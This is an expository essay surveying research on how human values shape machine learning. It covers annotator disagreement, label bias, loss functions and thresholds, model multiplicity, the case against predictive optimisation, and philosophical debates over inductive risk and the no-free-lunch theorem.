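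Annotators disagree systematically. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people to rate comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a comment toxic. Tuning a standard classifier to individual raters made it 86% more accurate on average, which suggests that much of the classifier's apparent error was disagreement among raters.

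Labels also vary with the annotators' politics. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A company that hired more annotators of the same kind would get more consistent labels with the same slant.

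An earlier study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), found that a classifier trained on one widely used set of labelled tweets flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9% of the inoffensive tweets in language typical of white users. Both figures depend on the annotators' judgements of which tweets were inoffensive. In an experiment, the researchers told some annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the design of the labelling task.

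Developers usually combine annotators' answers by majority vote, which discards information. A comment that three out of five annotators consider harmless gets the same label as one that all five consider harmless. The label also does not record who was outvoted.

Suppose a fifth of annotators belong to a minority that a comment insults. If 80% of that minority but only 20% of the other annotators find the comment offensive, then 32% of all annotators do. A panel of five drawn at random and deciding by majority vote will label it offensive only about 19% of the time. Adding annotators helps cancel out careless mistakes, but here it makes the minority's view even less likely to appear in the data.

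Annotators often make careless mistakes, so not all disagreement between them deserves preserving. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to separate mistakes from real disagreement by estimating how often annotators would contradict themselves if asked again. They then compared a toxicity classifier's predictions with the opinions each annotator would stick to. The classifier had a 95% chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one when scored against the majority labels, but only a 73% chance when scored against these individual opinions.

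Some developers now use language models as judges in place of people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to this practice. A language model could be more consistent than a panel of annotators, which would make its labels more reliable but not necessarily more valid. The ratings companies use to train chatbots raise similar questions about whose judgement they record.

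### ImageNet and the list of permitted answers

Annotators can choose only from the answers they are given. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that helped make modern image recognition possible. It took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures to match each word and paid people to check the matches. WordNet includes thousands of words for kinds of people, some of them insults or moral judgements, and these became categories in ImageNet.

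In *Excavating AI* (2019), Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen reported that ImageNet's category for alcoholics included a picture of a young man drinking beer, and its category for failures and losers included one of a child in sunglasses. Some of these labels might be errors that more careful checking could remove, but it is hard to see what a correct photograph of a loser would be. ImageNet's builders had accepted that losers were a visible kind of person when they adopted the list of categories, before any annotator saw a picture.

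In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020), who included several of ImageNet's creators, reviewed all 2,832 of the dataset's categories for people. They judged 1,593 unsafe, either because the word was itself offensive, like a racial slur, or because it could offend when applied to the wrong person, like a sexual orientation. They then asked people to rate how easy each of the remaining 1,239 was to picture, and only 158 scored high enough. "Philanthropist", for example, is inoffensive, but nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is one.

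The practical harm was smaller than these numbers suggest, because most researchers used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. But the usual checks would have been a poor safeguard for a model that used the whole list. Annotators might agree closely about who looks like a philanthropist, perhaps because they share a stereotype, and a model could then learn to predict their answers very accurately. Shorter lists can have the same problem. Amsterdam's welfare model learned from past cases that staff had found "investigation worthy" or not, which also treats a judgement about people as a fact about them.

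### Is a bad label just a mistake?

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded from their work with Optum that "label biases are fixable". They needed only a different column of data, without new mathematics or a special fairness technique. On this view, a bad label is like any other engineering fault. Someone finds it, everyone agrees it is wrong, and the developers replace it.

Other cases support them. Radiologists' standard gradings of knee X-rays explain little of the extra pain that Black patients report. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' own reports of pain from the X-rays, rather than the radiologists' gradings, using 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. The model accounted for about five times as much of the racial difference in pain as earlier measures had, *Assessing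 Pain Research* reports. Tools can also help with choosing a label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents one that identified the least biased of the three labels in the Optum case from only 1,024 patients, though someone still has to supply the candidate labels.

Rerunning the software with another variable is easy, Obermeyer told *Nature*, "but the hard part is: what is that other variable?" Statisticians have proposed ways to correct biased labels without replacing them, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that these methods rely on simplifying assumptions about the bias.

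Sometimes the right label could not exist. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, discusses a 1990s project that used machine learning to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether past patients had died, and there is no reason to think anyone had miscounted. Yet one algorithm learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A hospital that followed the model would have given asthmatics low priority and withheld the treatment that had kept them alive.

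The doctors wanted to know who would die if every patient got the same care. No hospital has records of that, and collecting them would mean withholding treatment from people with asthma. Tal argues that this is normal in medicine, where labels describe what happened but decision-makers want to know what would happen under different conditions.

Tal's remedy comes from the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, and no real clock contains one. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and include that uncertainty when they report its accuracy. Tal wants developers to do the same with labels, though the error in a hospital's labels will be much harder to estimate than the error in a clock.

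Treating a bad label as a mistake also assumes that people agree on the target. Optum's label was a mistake if places in the programme should go to the sickest patients. An insurer that mainly wanted to cut emergency admissions could defend the avoidable-cost label. With that label, 21.0% of the top group would be Black instead of 26.7%. More patient data would not settle which purpose the programme should serve.

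People may not agree on what counts as offensive language. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Jury Learning* that developers should stop using a majority vote to hide this disagreement. Their system predicts how each annotator would answer, and whoever runs the website must specify a jury, for example one in which half the members belong to the group that a comment is about. The juries that practitioners chose in the study changed 14% of the classifications.

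## What does a model's objective treat as important?

Suppose a lender has accurate records on past applicants, and everyone agrees on what counts as default. Its developers still have to choose the model's objective and the threshold for refusing a loan. In doing so, they decide how bad each kind of mistake is and how much a mistake about one person matters compared with a mistake about another. Someone must also have decided that the lender should predict default.

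### The cost of each kind of mistake

Suppose the model gives an applicant a risk of default *p*, and its scores are calibrated, so that 30% of the applicants who score 0.3 default, for example. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means refusing someone who would have repaid, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, which means lending to someone who defaults. If the lender flags the applicant, the chance of a mistake is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. If it makes the loan, the expected cost is *p* × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

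(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. A lender that loses $1,000 in interest when it refuses a good borrower and $4,000 when a borrower defaults has a cost ratio of 1 to 4, so it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 0.2. But this counts only the lender's own losses. Suppose a refusal also costs a good borrower $15,000, because the loan would have paid for a van they need for work. Wrongly refusing a good borrower now costs $16,000 in total, the ratio is 4 to 1, and the threshold rises to 0.8. An applicant with a 50% risk would be refused under the first calculation and accepted under the second.

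Developers who maximise accuracy have also chosen how to weigh false positives against false negatives. Accuracy counts both equally, which sets the decision threshold at a probability of 0.5. Few people would defend equal weighting for cancer screening, where a missed tumour can be fatal and a false alarm usually means another scan. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) say there is no agreement on how to weigh the two kinds of mistake for most uses of prediction in decisions about people. Philosophers call the chance of such harmful mistakes inductive risk, and some argue that it makes every uncertain conclusion depend partly on values.

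The formula works only if the scores are calibrated for the people they describe. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. Wang and colleagues report that courts there detain too many people as a result.

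When a model estimates an amount, the loss function determines what counts as the best estimate. Suppose five patients with identical records go on to cost $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $40,000. A model that minimises squared error will estimate the mean, $10,000, for each patient, because squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. A model that minimises absolute error will estimate the median, $3,000. The mean is more useful to an insurer planning its budget, and the median to a patient who wants to know the size of a typical bill.

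Developers also choose loss functions for convenience. Sterkenburg describes an early system for reading handwritten digits. The natural loss would have been the number of digits the system misread, but the training method needed a loss that changes smoothly, so the developers used squared error.

### Averages and small groups

Training usually minimises the average loss over everyone in the data. Suppose 900 people belong to one group and 100 to another, and the developers can choose between two models.

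| | Errors in the group of 900 | Errors in the group of 100 | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 (7.5%) |
| Model B | 72 (8%) | 8 (8%) | 80 (8%) |

Minimising the average error selects model A, which makes five fewer mistakes in total. It makes 27 fewer in the larger group but 22 more in the smaller one, where it is wrong about nearly a third of people.

The average has a moral case behind it, since it weights every person's error equally and model A misjudges fewer people. But someone could instead weight each group equally, which makes A's error rate 17.5% and B's 8%. Even someone who doesn't go that far should prefer B if they think a mistake in the smaller group is a quarter worse than one in the larger group, perhaps because members of the smaller group have fewer other lenders to turn to.

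The result also depends on who is in the data. If the lender had recorded enough members of the smaller group for them to make up more than 12% of the records instead of 10%, and the error rates had stayed the same, model B would have had the lower average and the lender would have ended up with it.

### What influential papers count as success

Giving every error equal weight is standard practice in research. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

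Performance appeared in 96 of the papers, generalisation (doing well on new data or tasks) in 89, and efficiency in 84. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Sixty-eight mentioned no social need that the work might serve, and only four rigorously argued that it served one. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harms. The papers consistently measured performance as average correctness with equal weights, and Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of alternatives.

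These counts are good evidence of what researchers write when they want to impress reviewers. They are weaker evidence of how a bank builds a loan model, and a paper on faster training methods may not be meant for any particular use. The newest papers date from 2019, and pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed. Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field's values favour those who already have power, a conclusion that requires more interpretation than the counts do. For example, they point out that only 15% of the papers that praised efficiency described using few resources as valuable, while others described efficiency as a way to build larger systems.

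### Choosing among equally accurate models

Even with the data and the loss function fixed, many models may be almost equally accurate. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, measured how much freedom this gives developers. If a model flags an applicant whose true risk is 0.55, the flag has a 55% chance of being right and removing it has a 45% chance, so removing it adds a tenth of a mistake on average. In general, reversing the decision more likely to be right for an applicant with true risk *p* adds |2*p* − 1| mistakes on average, which is close to zero when *p* is near 0.5. A lender with 1,000 applicants could change its decisions for 50 such applicants and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

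Dai and colleagues used this to look for models with the smallest gap between two groups' selection rates. They tried it on three standard datasets: 1,000 German credit records, about 46,000 census records and about 184,000 health records. On the credit and health data, they could remove the gap entirely while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On the census data, removing it lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models chosen at random from those of similar accuracy were much less fair than the fairest ones, so a team that looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find a fair model.

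These figures are probably optimistic, because Dai and colleagues counted any list of yes-or-no decisions as a model, including lists that ordinary training might never produce. Their search also used people's group membership directly, and lawyers disagree about when that is legal.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, searched within a chosen class of models instead. They found that COMPAS, the commercial risk score at issue in the *Loomis* case, had larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any model in that class that performed about as well. This is strong evidence that COMPAS could have been as accurate with smaller disparities, at least at predicting what the records counted as reoffending.

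Most methods for training fair models require developers to say how large a gap between groups they will accept, and then minimise error within that limit. In Coston and colleagues' method, developers instead say how much performance they will give up, and the algorithm minimises the gap. A bank may find it easier to name an acceptable default rate than an acceptable racial disparity.

A company accused of disparate impact under American law can defend its model as a business necessity, often by arguing that reducing the disparity would make the model less accurate. Multiplicity matters because the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Black and colleagues, whose work Dai and colleagues build on, argue that since such alternatives probably exist, companies should have to look for them before using a model. But Laufer and colleagues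 showed that finding the fairest model is computationally hard in general, and a model that looks fairer on the data used in the search may not be fairer for new applicants. In consumer lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's decision to stop enforcing disparate impact has also weakened the incentive to search.

Applicants may reasonably find multiplicity disturbing, because when two equally accurate models disagree about someone, that person's refusal may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) discusses a proposal to decide such cases by an open lottery. It also notes that if different companies chose different good models, the same people would be less likely to be refused everywhere.

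### How a business goal becomes a prediction task

A model can be accurate and still serve a doubtful goal. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how some American universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A $20,000 scholarship could cover a poor student's tuition for a year. If the university splits that money into four discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere, it can earn an extra $240,000 over four years. More accurate predictions would make this strategy more profitable without helping the poor student.

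Goals rarely reach developers as ready-made prediction tasks, so someone has to translate them into such tasks. Researchers call this problem formulation. One of two researchers studying the process worked for six months in 2017 on the data science team of a large American company. The company owned a business the researchers call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan.

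CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The team first decided that a good lead was someone a particular dealer was likely to finance, so the task was to match people with dealers. But few dealers shared their past decisions, so the team didn't have enough data. The business analysts believed that a credit score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of financing, so the task became predicting whose score was above 500.

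This didn't work either. CarCorp had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Many people were in the 476 to 525 range, which includes scores on both sides of the cut-off, and the models did little better than chance at telling which side they were on. The team tried free tax data and decided against buying more detailed credit data, and the company eventually halted the project.

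The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given most people some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would also have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. With the cut-off, people below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even if one would have financed them. But the cut-off might also have introduced dealers to customers unlike those they had chosen before. Passi and Barocas conclude that which version is fairer depends on whether one cares more about access to loans or about reducing dealers' bias.

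The team never explicitly debated this. Its choices depended much more on the available data, the cost of getting more and the difficulty of the task. Passi and Barocas observed similar patterns in the company's other projects. CarCorp never used the model, so the case cannot show how either version would have affected borrowers.

### The case against predicting

Wang and colleagues question whether institutions should make many of these predictions at all. They use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then use the prediction to decide how to treat that person. They collected 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and other documents, and studied eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and Optum's Impact Pro.

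They introduce the problem with an imaginary American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects fewer accidents and more teenage drivers. But the model favours wealthy neighbourhoods, families cannot plan for when a child will be allowed to drive, and teenagers who fail have no useful way to appeal. Although an age limit is crude, everyone knows in advance what it requires.

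Wang and colleagues make seven objections to predictive optimisation and argue that none has an easy technical fix. One is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if the student is moving to another city. The decision can also change the outcome. For example, setting higher bail because of someone's predicted risk can make them more likely to reoffend.

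Another objection is that people's futures are hard to predict. COMPAS had access to 137 inputs, yet a simple model with two was nearly as accurate. People also adapt to the rules. One proposal for allocating donor kidneys would have favoured patients whom a model expected to live longest after a transplant. It failed partly because patients would have had less reason to look after their own kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant.

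Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify each one before anyone uses it, whereas at present critics usually have to prove harm afterwards. In the version published in 2024, they reword the thesis, saying that the problems cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms".

Their evidence supports demanding justification for such systems better than it supports a general verdict on them. They chose the eight systems partly for how serious and widespread these were, so the sample may not be typical. For one, a life insurance model, the evidence on all seven objections is only partial or circumstantial, which they attribute partly to some developers' secrecy. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, and that predicting who might want a holiday advertisement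 needs much less justification than predicting crime because the stakes are lower.

They suggest alternatives such as simple written rules, lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and changes to the institution itself. For example, courts could help defendants get to their hearings instead of detaining those a model predicts will miss them.

Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy decisions need only a good prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because taking the umbrella won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that few real decisions are like this. They say they found none that could be made without asking what effects the intervention would have.

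### What a written objective reveals

The alternatives to prediction also involve trade-offs, which people often leave unstated. Wang and colleagues discuss a defence of prediction by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who compare it with the rules that officials write for welfare programmes. Officials start with a vague aim, such as helping the deserving, and pick categories that seem relevant. They seldom test whether the rules achieve the aim, and interest groups can lobby to have their members included. Someone who decides by personal judgement may not have to state an aim, but developers have to write one down because a learning algorithm cannot run without an objective.

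Other people can then work out what the objective implies. Rearranging the threshold formula gives

c_FP / c_FN = *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *t* is the threshold. Suppose a court announces that it will detain everyone whose risk of committing a violent crime is above 10%. If the threshold reflects the court's view of the costs, it considers needlessly detaining someone one ninth as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. The public can argue about that figure. A judge who decides each case separately also has to balance these harms, but may never have put a number on them, and the judge in the next courtroom may balance them quite differently.

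Wang and colleagues agree that formal models can make discrimination easier to see, and cite the investigation of COMPAS as an example. But they worry that a model applies one view of fairness to everyone, whereas people making decisions can keep discussing their values as they go. Such discussion is an advantage when it happens, but a judge working alone through a long list of cases may have little opportunity for it.

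Writing down an objective doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. CarCorp's team specified two precise prediction tasks without debating what either would mean for borrowers. An objective also leaves out options that nobody considered. A court could publish its detention threshold and the trade-offs behind it without revealing whether anyone had considered offering defendants a lift to their hearings.

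In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose giving the people affected by a system a say in its objective. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. They would first ask a group whether the system should be built at all. Their framework is theoretical, and they have not yet tested it with real stakeholders.

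## Could a learning algorithm be free of values even in principle?

People choose a model's data, label and objective, but the learning algorithm is a mathematical procedure. Some engineers conclude that the algorithm cannot be a source of bias. In 2020, a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the photographs used in training, most of which showed white people.

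Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, replies that an algorithm is a set of rules for a particular task, and the same rules can be fair for one task and unfair for another. Alphabetical order is a harmless way to arrange the queues at a conference desk. But in 2020, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes, and then took too long to hire enough teachers. Although there was nothing wrong with the list of names, pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

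A more careful school board could have avoided this. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks the harder question of whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could build a value-free algorithm for use on real people.

### The value-free ideal

Every prediction goes beyond the evidence. Two loan models might fit the records of 1,000 past borrowers equally well but make different predictions about the next applicant, and the records cannot show which is right. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It means that engineers and scientists need a further standard for choosing between conclusions. In 1977, the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed five: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers came to call these epistemic values, because they seem to help people find the truth.

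According to the value-free ideal, scientists deciding what the evidence supports should rely only on that evidence and on epistemic values, not moral, social or political ones. The ideal allows other values to influence what scientists study. Showing that many scientists are biased does not refute it, since it concerns how they should reason. Its opponents have to show that even a perfect reasoner could not follow it. In *For Values in Science*, Brown reports a near consensus against the ideal among philosophers who specialise in the subject, but some of their arguments prove much more than others.

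### Inductive risk

The best-known argument starts from inductive risk, the chance that an uncertain conclusion is wrong, with consequences for someone. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
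3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Researchers often use a fixed standard, such as accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, but Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such figures. Applying the same figure to drugs and buckles would still be a judgement about how much the mistakes matter.

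In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Ratti and Russo (2024), in *Science and values*, describe her example of scientists testing whether an air pollutant is toxic. A false positive would cause needless alarm and expensive regulation, while a false negative would damage people's health. Douglas argued that these risks bear on how scientists choose methods and classify data, as well as on their final verdict. For instance, if a tissue sample might show a tumour, counting it as a tumour makes a false positive more likely, and ignoring it makes a false negative more likely.

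The standard reply comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in 1956 challenged the first step. He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis has a probability of, say, 30% and leave other people to decide what to do about it. This view is attractive for risk scores because a court might use the same score to decide whom to detain or whom to help, and the score's developers can't know how bad a mistake would be in each case. The formula for a decision threshold also separates the probability from how bad each kind of mistake would be. But Jeffrey was less confident in this view than many who cite it, and Sterkenburg notes that he saw "great difficulties" in it.

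Rudner anticipated the reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis *that the probability is 30%*, and could be wrong about that too. This argument isn't very convincing by itself, because someone can be 30% confident that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence.

A more convincing point is that real scientists seldom have exact probabilities in their heads. They have to build a statistical model to get them, and each choice they make in building it could be mistaken. Johnson considers whether computers might come closer than people to ideal reasoning about probability, but also cites research suggesting that early choices compound in a complex model. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because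 of how they have to report their results. An adviser whose estimate lies between 20% and 40% might have to choose between "low" and "medium" on a form, and would have to think about which mistake would be worse.

Johnson adds that few learning systems only output probabilities. An accuracy of 75% might be acceptable for a camera that switches on office lights when it detects a person, but a self-driving car that has to avoid pedestrians needs to be almost perfect.

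This part of the argument succeeds, because whoever puts a system into use has to decide that it is accurate enough, and evidence about its accuracy can't settle how much its mistakes matter. But the argument proves less about the learning step itself. If an algorithm produced a reliable probability and someone else decided how to use it, Jeffrey's reply would still partly hold.

### Can people separate epistemic values from the rest?

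The philosopher of science Helen Longino instead questioned the distinction on which the ideal depends. In 1995, she drew up a rival to Kuhn's list from feminist work on science. Her list included novelty, complexity of interaction and applicability to human needs. Kuhn's list favours theories that are consistent with accepted ones, which helps to preserve the neglect of women if the accepted theories have ignored them. Longino's preference for novelty helps to end that neglect by favouring theories that differ from the accepted ones.

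Johnson finds two arguments here against a sharp line between epistemic and other values. One concerns how people justify their standards:

1. Evidence alone does not settle a conclusion, so researchers need further standards.
2. These standards can conflict, so researchers have to justify following one and not another.
3. Their justification depends on social or political values.
4. The standards they choose are therefore not purely epistemic.

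The other concerns what a standard amounts to in a particular setting:

1. What people regard as a simple theory depends partly on what they treat as the normal case.
2. Societies often treat members of a privileged group as the normal case.
3. Researchers who prefer simple theories can therefore favour that group without meaning to.

Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have had. Many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous.

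Johnson then applies both arguments to machine learning. A developer might choose a model with a fixed form, such as a straight line, because it is simple, or a more flexible one because it can represent more varied cases. To justify the choice, the developer will probably have to say what the program is for, which brings in social and political facts. Likewise, a loss function meant to reflect how serious mistakes really are will also reflect whatever makes them serious.

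The Ambien case shows that a technical simplification can favour one group. But the recommended dose was also a factual mistake, and researchers who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to study women separately. The case is therefore better evidence that people can apply epistemic values badly than that such values are really political. The third step of the argument about justification is true of some choices, but Johnson needs it to be true of all of them.

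To close this gap, Johnson suggests that every justification has to stop somewhere, and that deciding where is a practical matter. Sterkenburg replies by appealing to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked what justifies our expectation that the future will resemble the past. If nothing ultimately does, then moral and political values don't either.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

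One could object that arguments based on cases like Ambien show only that scientists are imperfect, or that values matter only in practical fields such as medicine. Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, tries to avoid both objections by starting from the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that David Wolpert proved in the 1990s and that applies to every learning algorithm.

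Suppose a lender uses a trained model to predict whether three new applicants will repay. There are eight possible combinations of outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, whatever happened to past borrowers, then each prediction has an even chance of being right, and any three predictions will average 1.5 correct. This is true of an advanced neural network, a coin toss and a program that always predicts the opposite of what happened before. Wolpert proved more generally that, averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm does equally well on cases it has not seen.

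Dotan builds the following argument on this theorem:

1. If we assume nothing about the problem, all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy.
2. Accuracy therefore gives us no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the same data.
3. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, can't help, because we would have to justify them without relying on accuracy.
4. We need something else to choose between hypotheses, and non-epistemic values are the natural candidates.

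An earlier summary, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, explains that the conclusion is meant to hold for every empirical science and for any reasoner, even a perfect one.

The first step gives every possible problem equal weight. Sterkenburg points out that this is a very strong assumption, even though it sounds like assuming nothing. It describes a world in which past cases give no information about new ones, so no algorithm can learn there. Giving everything equal weight is also ambiguous. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. Half of the cubes have sides shorter than 1 cm if every side length is equally likely, but only an eighth do if every volume is equally likely.

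Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that the theorems concern only the case where all problems get equal weight. A prior assigns probabilities to the possible problems before anyone has seen the data. For any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many priors" under which the first does better as there are under which the second does. But this is a reason to treat the algorithms as equals only if we should also treat all the priors as equals, which raises the same difficulty.

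But Dotan's argument doesn't depend on equal weights. According to a weaker version of the theorem, every learning algorithm does badly on some possible problems. This is enough to show that an algorithm can't succeed without assumptions about the problem it faces. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, likewise criticises the belief that machine learning can draw conclusions from data without theory. The theorem therefore shows that people must add something to the data, but not that they must add moral or political values.

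### What kind of assumptions do algorithms need?

Sterkenburg argues that many of these assumptions are about facts. If chemists believe that every crystalline substance has one characteristic crystal form, they can examine one sample of a salt and conclude that other samples will have the same form. Their belief goes beyond the sample, but it is still a belief about crystals. They rely on it because they think it is true, which is an epistemic reason even if the belief turns out to be false.

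The rules that algorithms follow can also have an epistemic justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the theorems treat algorithms as working from data alone. In practice, people combine a general learning rule with assumptions about the domain. One basic rule is to pick, from a set of possible models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. People build their assumptions into the set they choose.

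Mathematicians can prove that this rule works well relative to the set. Suppose the set contains *N* models, and the *n* training cases are independent random draws from the same population as future cases. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the chosen model will exceed that of the best model in the set by no more than

2 × √( ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*) ).

With 1,000 models, 10,000 training cases and δ set at 5%, this limit is 4.6 percentage points. With 10<sup>100</sup> models, it is about 22 points. The guarantee holds whatever patterns the population contains. But if every model in the set is bad, the best one will be bad too.

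The formula also weakens Dotan's third step. A smaller set of models gives a stronger guarantee, so a developer can prefer a simple set for the sake of accuracy. Sterkenburg replies to Johnson's argument about justification that theorists worked out such rules to classify accurately. An engineer with a social or commercial purpose can still rely on the theorists' reasons.

Sterkenburg then turns to a real system, which LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It learned from postcodes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York, with each digit shown as a grid of 16 by 16 grey pixels. The developers chose a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image, for epistemic reasons. They knew that a detector for a short curve is likely to be useful anywhere in an image, and that a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. Sharing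 detectors also left fewer weights to adjust, and so a smaller set of possible models, which they expected to help the system read new digits correctly.

Other choices had partly practical reasons. The developers used squared error for convenience and picked a range of random starting weights that suited the network's other components. Neither choice was the only one compatible with the evidence. Sterkenburg concludes that building a real algorithm always involves some non-epistemic reasons, but leaves open whether practical convenience belongs with the ethical and social values Johnson has in mind. If it doesn't, the learning step in this example may not have been value-laden.

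The project to read handwritten mail as a whole involved value judgements. Somebody decided to automate work that people had been doing, and decided that mail from one city was representative enough. The developers reported that the system misread some styles of handwriting that were missing from its training data.

Sterkenburg also accepts that the learning step is hard to isolate. The loss function is part of the algorithm, but it also defines the problem the algorithm is meant to solve, including how much each kind of mistake matters. Johnson's conclusion is therefore right about most systems that affect people, but more because of inductive risk and the details of design than because of any general failure to separate epistemic values from others.

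The epistemic case for learning rules is weakest for large modern neural networks. They can represent so many different models that guarantees like the one above give almost no information about them. They often do well on new cases anyway, and Sterkenburg notes that theorists do not yet understand why.

### Which influences are legitimate?

If values influence a system, people need a way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, defends the value-free ideal by arguing that anyone who abandons it has to accept some bad scientific practices, such as slanting a study towards its funder's interests. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes five kinds of proposal for avoiding this result.

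| What the proposal looks at | Test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The value itself | Is it a good value, such as fairness or transparency? | People disagree about which values are good and which matter most. |
| Its consequences | Does the system perform well? | Someone has to choose the measure of performance, which may leave out real harms. |
| Its role | Does the value affect only how much evidence people require? | People can block an unwelcome conclusion by demanding more and more evidence. |
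| Other people's expectations | Does the choice follow standards that others rely on? | The accepted standards may be bad. |
| The whole institution | Does the research take place under fair conditions? | This gives little guidance on any single choice. |

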